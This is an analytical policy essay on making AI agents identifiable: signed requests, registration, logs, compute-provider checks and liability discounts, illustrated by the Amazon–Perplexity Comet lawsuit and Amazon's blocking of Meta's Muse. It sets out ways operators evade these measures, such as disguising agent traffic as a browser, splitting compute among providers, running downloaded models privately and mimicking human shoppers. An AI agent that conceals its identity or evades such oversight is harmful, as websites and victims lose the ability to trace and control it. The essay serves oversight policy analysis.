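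Victims can prepare for some of this themselves. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, so that a provider's filter can't block the investigation and stolen login details aren't sent outside the organisation. A company with its own engineers could realistically do this. The hinge supplier has a website, a few staff and probably nobody who reads its server logs, so it might learn of a break-in by a stranger's agent only if the agent's operator chose to tell it.

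## Whether the measures reach operators who do not cooperate

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, but a fraudster who broke into the hinge supplier's website would keep quiet. Every visibility measure leaves much of the work to the operator, who has to publish the tests, sign the requests, file the registration or keep the log. How well a measure works therefore depends on whether the operator is willing to do that work.

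Some operators comply willingly. The hinge platform has 10,000 customers and a reputation to protect, so it might sign its requests once the software is cheap enough. Test reports, registers and event logs all work with companies like this, and the main obstacle is cost.

Other operators comply if it benefits them. The maker of a shopping assistant may not object to signatures, but will leave them out if shops use them to block its agent. Such a company will adopt signed identifiers and registration only if they bring better access or if it is penalized for not using them.

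Operators with harmful plans avoid measures that would expose them. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home to send false invoices can skip the test report, register under someone else's name and delete the agent's log. Only measures that other people control, such as a bank's refusal to deal with the agent or a victim's own server log, will affect this person.

### Four places to require compliance

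Regulators could most easily start with the deployers of hosted models, because an agent's inputs and outputs already pass through their machines. A rule requiring a platform to sign requests and keep logs would cover all its customers, though the platform would bear the expense and its users would lose some privacy. But a user can avoid such a rule by assembling an agent from several companies' systems, with one model to plan and another to read web pages. Chan and colleagues point out that each deployer may then consider its part too minor to apply visibility measures.

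A service provider can refuse agents that have no identifier, wherever they run and whoever made the model. The provider has to pay for the checks and will lose some honest customers. An agent can evade the rule by using the ordinary website as a person would, instead of the interface built for software. Chan and colleagues expect many developers to choose the software interface because it is more convenient. For high-risk actions, a service could also require proof of a human's identity, as banks do, although an agent might present forged or stolen documents.

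A compute provider can identify customers that use a lot of computing power, ask whether their work involves agents, and require proof of identifiers or logs. This suits very large deployments because renting hardware is often cheaper than buying it. But heavy use doesn't reveal its purpose, so the provider would also have to question film studios and weather forecasters. An operator could also avoid scrutiny by splitting the work among providers. If the threshold were 100 machines, an operator who needed 300 could rent 75 from each of four providers, and none would ask questions unless they compared customer lists.

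As an alternative to turning unidentified agents away, Chan and colleagues suggest that courts could consider compliance when deciding who pays for harm. They cite the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed shielding companies from private lawsuits if they follow good security practice. Under such a shield, victims may recover less from a company that followed the standard but still harmed them.

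A discount on damages also appeals to the wrong operators. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £100,000 of damage, signing guarantees that the agent's operator will be traced, and a court halves the damages for operators that sign.

| Chance that the victim traces an unsigned agent | Operator's expected yearly bill without signing | Expected yearly bill with signing |
|---|---|---|
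| 100% | £1,000 | £500 |
| 20% | £200 | £500 |

An operator that victims would find anyway saves £500 by signing its agent, while one that usually escapes would pay £300 more. Signing would save the second operator money only if courts awarded more than £250,000 for £100,000 of damage whenever a victim traced an unsigned agent. Even awards that large would not persuade an operator with no money to lose to sign.

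### Downloaded models on private hardware

A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is both the deployer and the compute provider. No outside company processes the prompts, and no cloud account shows how many agents are running. A law could still require this person to keep logs, but nobody would be able to tell if they didn't. The remaining checks are the services the agent visits and, if a victim can find out who ran the agent, the courts.

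In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought deployers probably handled a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That advantage lasts only until a downloadable model catches up. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best hosted ones by about three months on average. The lag is longer for someone with one home computer, because the largest downloadable models need expensive machines. But a lag of months still gives defenders limited time to prepare, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

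Downloaded models can already do demanding security work. Hugging Face used one on its own machines to analyse the July intrusion. A criminal could do the same to hide an attack from model companies.

Defenders of visibility measures can reply that the best-known break-ins of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are identifiable companies with staff and logs. Rules for such companies would therefore cover some of the most capable agents, including swarms too large to run on private hardware. This is a good reason to regulate these companies first, but it is weak evidence about how much harm hidden operators do, because the public knows about many of these cases only through the companies' own disclosures.

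### The dispute over Perplexity's Comet

The best-documented conflict over unidentified agents involves Perplexity, which complies with some requests and resists others. The company makes an AI search engine and Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant. It had already been accused of disguising its traffic. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that banned automated visitors, then asked Perplexity's search service about them and received details of their contents. Cloudflare reported that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, they received requests labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser and sent from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from collecting pages in bulk.

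On 31 October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity immediately stop using Comet's agents to enter Amazon's store covertly, writing that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later. It called Perplexity's conduct a trespass with code instead of a lockpick, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025).

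The case depended on how the Comet browser works. According to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, the browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon receives requests only from the user's computer. Perplexity chose not to add a User-Agent name that would have shown the assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's User-Agent name after Amazon first blocked it.

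Perplexity argued that the assistant in its Comet browser is like Apple's Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details. On this view, the user visits the shop and the software helps. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas Comet's assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers.

The comparison with Safari holds for the purchase, which the user requested and pays for. It is weaker for the steps between the request and the purchase, because Safari doesn't send Apple a picture of each page to find out where to click. The comparison also doesn't justify leaving the assistant unidentified, since a person who phones a shop for their employer can say so and still have the right to buy.

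Perplexity had an understandable commercial reason not to label Comet honestly, since a label would have let Amazon, which launched its own agents in 2025, block a competitor's product. Perplexity said that Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

### What the courts have decided

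A 2016 ruling in a case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures supported Amazon's position. The same appeals court held then that a platform could withdraw an outside company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this approach to AI agents before the Comet case. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's purchases on Amazon, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The appeals court soon put the order on hold and cancelled it on 4 August.

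Smith's opinion rests on the word "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is the user's tool. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but on the evidence so far it had not itself accessed Amazon's servers. The court also worried that if Perplexity were committing a crime, shoppers who used its assistant might be guilty of helping.

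The court limited its decision to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or whether evidence of greater control over the assistant would change the result. It also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling remained in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

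On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The previous evening it had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, which Amazon said did not identify itself while browsing. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. Meta had earlier declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

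Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity continues, and no court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, a federal judge cut part of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

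For now, a US website that wants agents to identify themselves has a stronger basis in its contract with customers than in hacking law, at least if the agent works as Comet does. Relying on the contract draws the user into the dispute, because the contract is with the user rather than the company whose agent doesn't identify itself.

The Muse case also shows that a large shop can block an agent that doesn't announce itself, though this takes work. In the Perplexity case, Amazon claimed the cost of the many hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The hinge supplier has no such staff and would have to buy detection from a company like Cloudflare.

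A broad right to exclude users' tools would also harm the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the appeal, points out that journalists and researchers study platforms with tools that users voluntarily let into their accounts. If hacking law banned such tools whenever a platform objected, the platform could decide who could investigate it.

### Whether partial coverage is enough

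Some advocates accept that hidden operators will never sign their requests. They argue that this doesn't matter because, if nearly all honest agents signed, the remaining unsigned ones would deserve more suspicion. The argument depends on honest agents signing and on websites checking for signatures.

At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found signatures on the requests of only one agent out of 30, though signing and checking were already becoming easier. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud division introduced Web Bot Auth signatures for agents that use its hosted browser, so that they would run into fewer CAPTCHAs. The network companies Cloudflare and Akamai can check such signatures for the websites they protect, so a small shop could start checking without writing any software. It is unclear from these products' availability how many websites check signatures or let signed agents in.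 A shop may also want to identify agents in order to refuse them, as Amazon's retail business has shown.

Suppose both conditions were met. A large shop receives a million visits a day, 900,000 from people and 100,000 from agents, of which 1,000 are harmful. It admits signed agents and uses software to look for agents among the unsigned visits. The software catches 90% of the unsigned agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

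| Visits flagged each day | No agent signs | 95% of honest agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 900 | 900 |
| Honest agents | 89,100 | 4,455 |
| People | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of flagged visits from harmful agents | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| Share of flagged visits from people | 9% | 63% |

Signatures make the harmful agents about seven times easier to find among the flagged visits. They don't help the 9,000 people flagged by mistake, who now make up most of the visitors the shop would refuse. The shop would probably also refuse the same people repeatedly, perhaps those who use privacy tools, an old browser or only a keyboard.

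The shop could slow flagged visitors down or ask them to confirm a payment instead of refusing them. But it can't expect the software to keep catching 90% of harmful agents. The operators of those agents can study what gets an agent flagged and imitate human shoppers more closely. There may also be little to detect when requests come from a real customer's computer and account, as they do with Comet. A harmful operator could also register a new domain and sign its agent's requests.

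Partial coverage is therefore useful for sorting and limiting agent traffic, but a missing signature is a poor reason to refuse someone. Checks work best when limited to a few serious actions. If the shop checked only payments above £500, it would bother far fewer people, and they would be less surprised to be asked for confirmation.

### Voluntary standards, access conditions and legal duties

| Operator | Voluntary standard | Condition on access | Legal duty |
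|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge platform, which complies willingly | Adopts it if the tools are cheap | Complies and gains access | Complies, and competitors bear the same cost |
| Maker of a shopping assistant, which complies if it pays | Leaves out the label if shops block labelled agents | Signs if signing brings access | Signs if the likely penalty exceeds the lost business |
| Fraudster, who hides | Ignores it | Makes the agent imitate a person | Breaks the law until someone finds them |

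Chan and colleagues favour exploring voluntary standards because they let people find out where a measure helps before a government writes it into law. They acknowledge that such standards may reveal nothing about malicious use. The Comet dispute suggests that a voluntary label can also fail even among well-known companies when it mainly gives a shop a way to exclude them.

Conditions on access can give uncooperative operators a reason to identify themselves, but only if a shop offers access in return. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse altogether, so a signature alone might not have satisfied Amazon. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would pair a duty to register with a right of access to large platforms, which would remove the main reason for a company like Perplexity to stay unidentified. Shops would lose some freedom to choose whom they deal with, a real loss for a retailer that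 believes agents give its customers a worse service.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a legal duty could apply only to businesses above a certain size, which would include the hinge platform and spare the joinery firm. A foreign address doesn't necessarily protect a company. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in New York largely refused to release Oxylabs, a data-scraping company based in Lithuania, from a lawsuit by Reddit. But Reddit knew which company to sue. If someone attacked the hinge supplier with a downloaded model on a private computer, the supplier might have only an IP address, and would need the police or an internet provider to connect it to a name.
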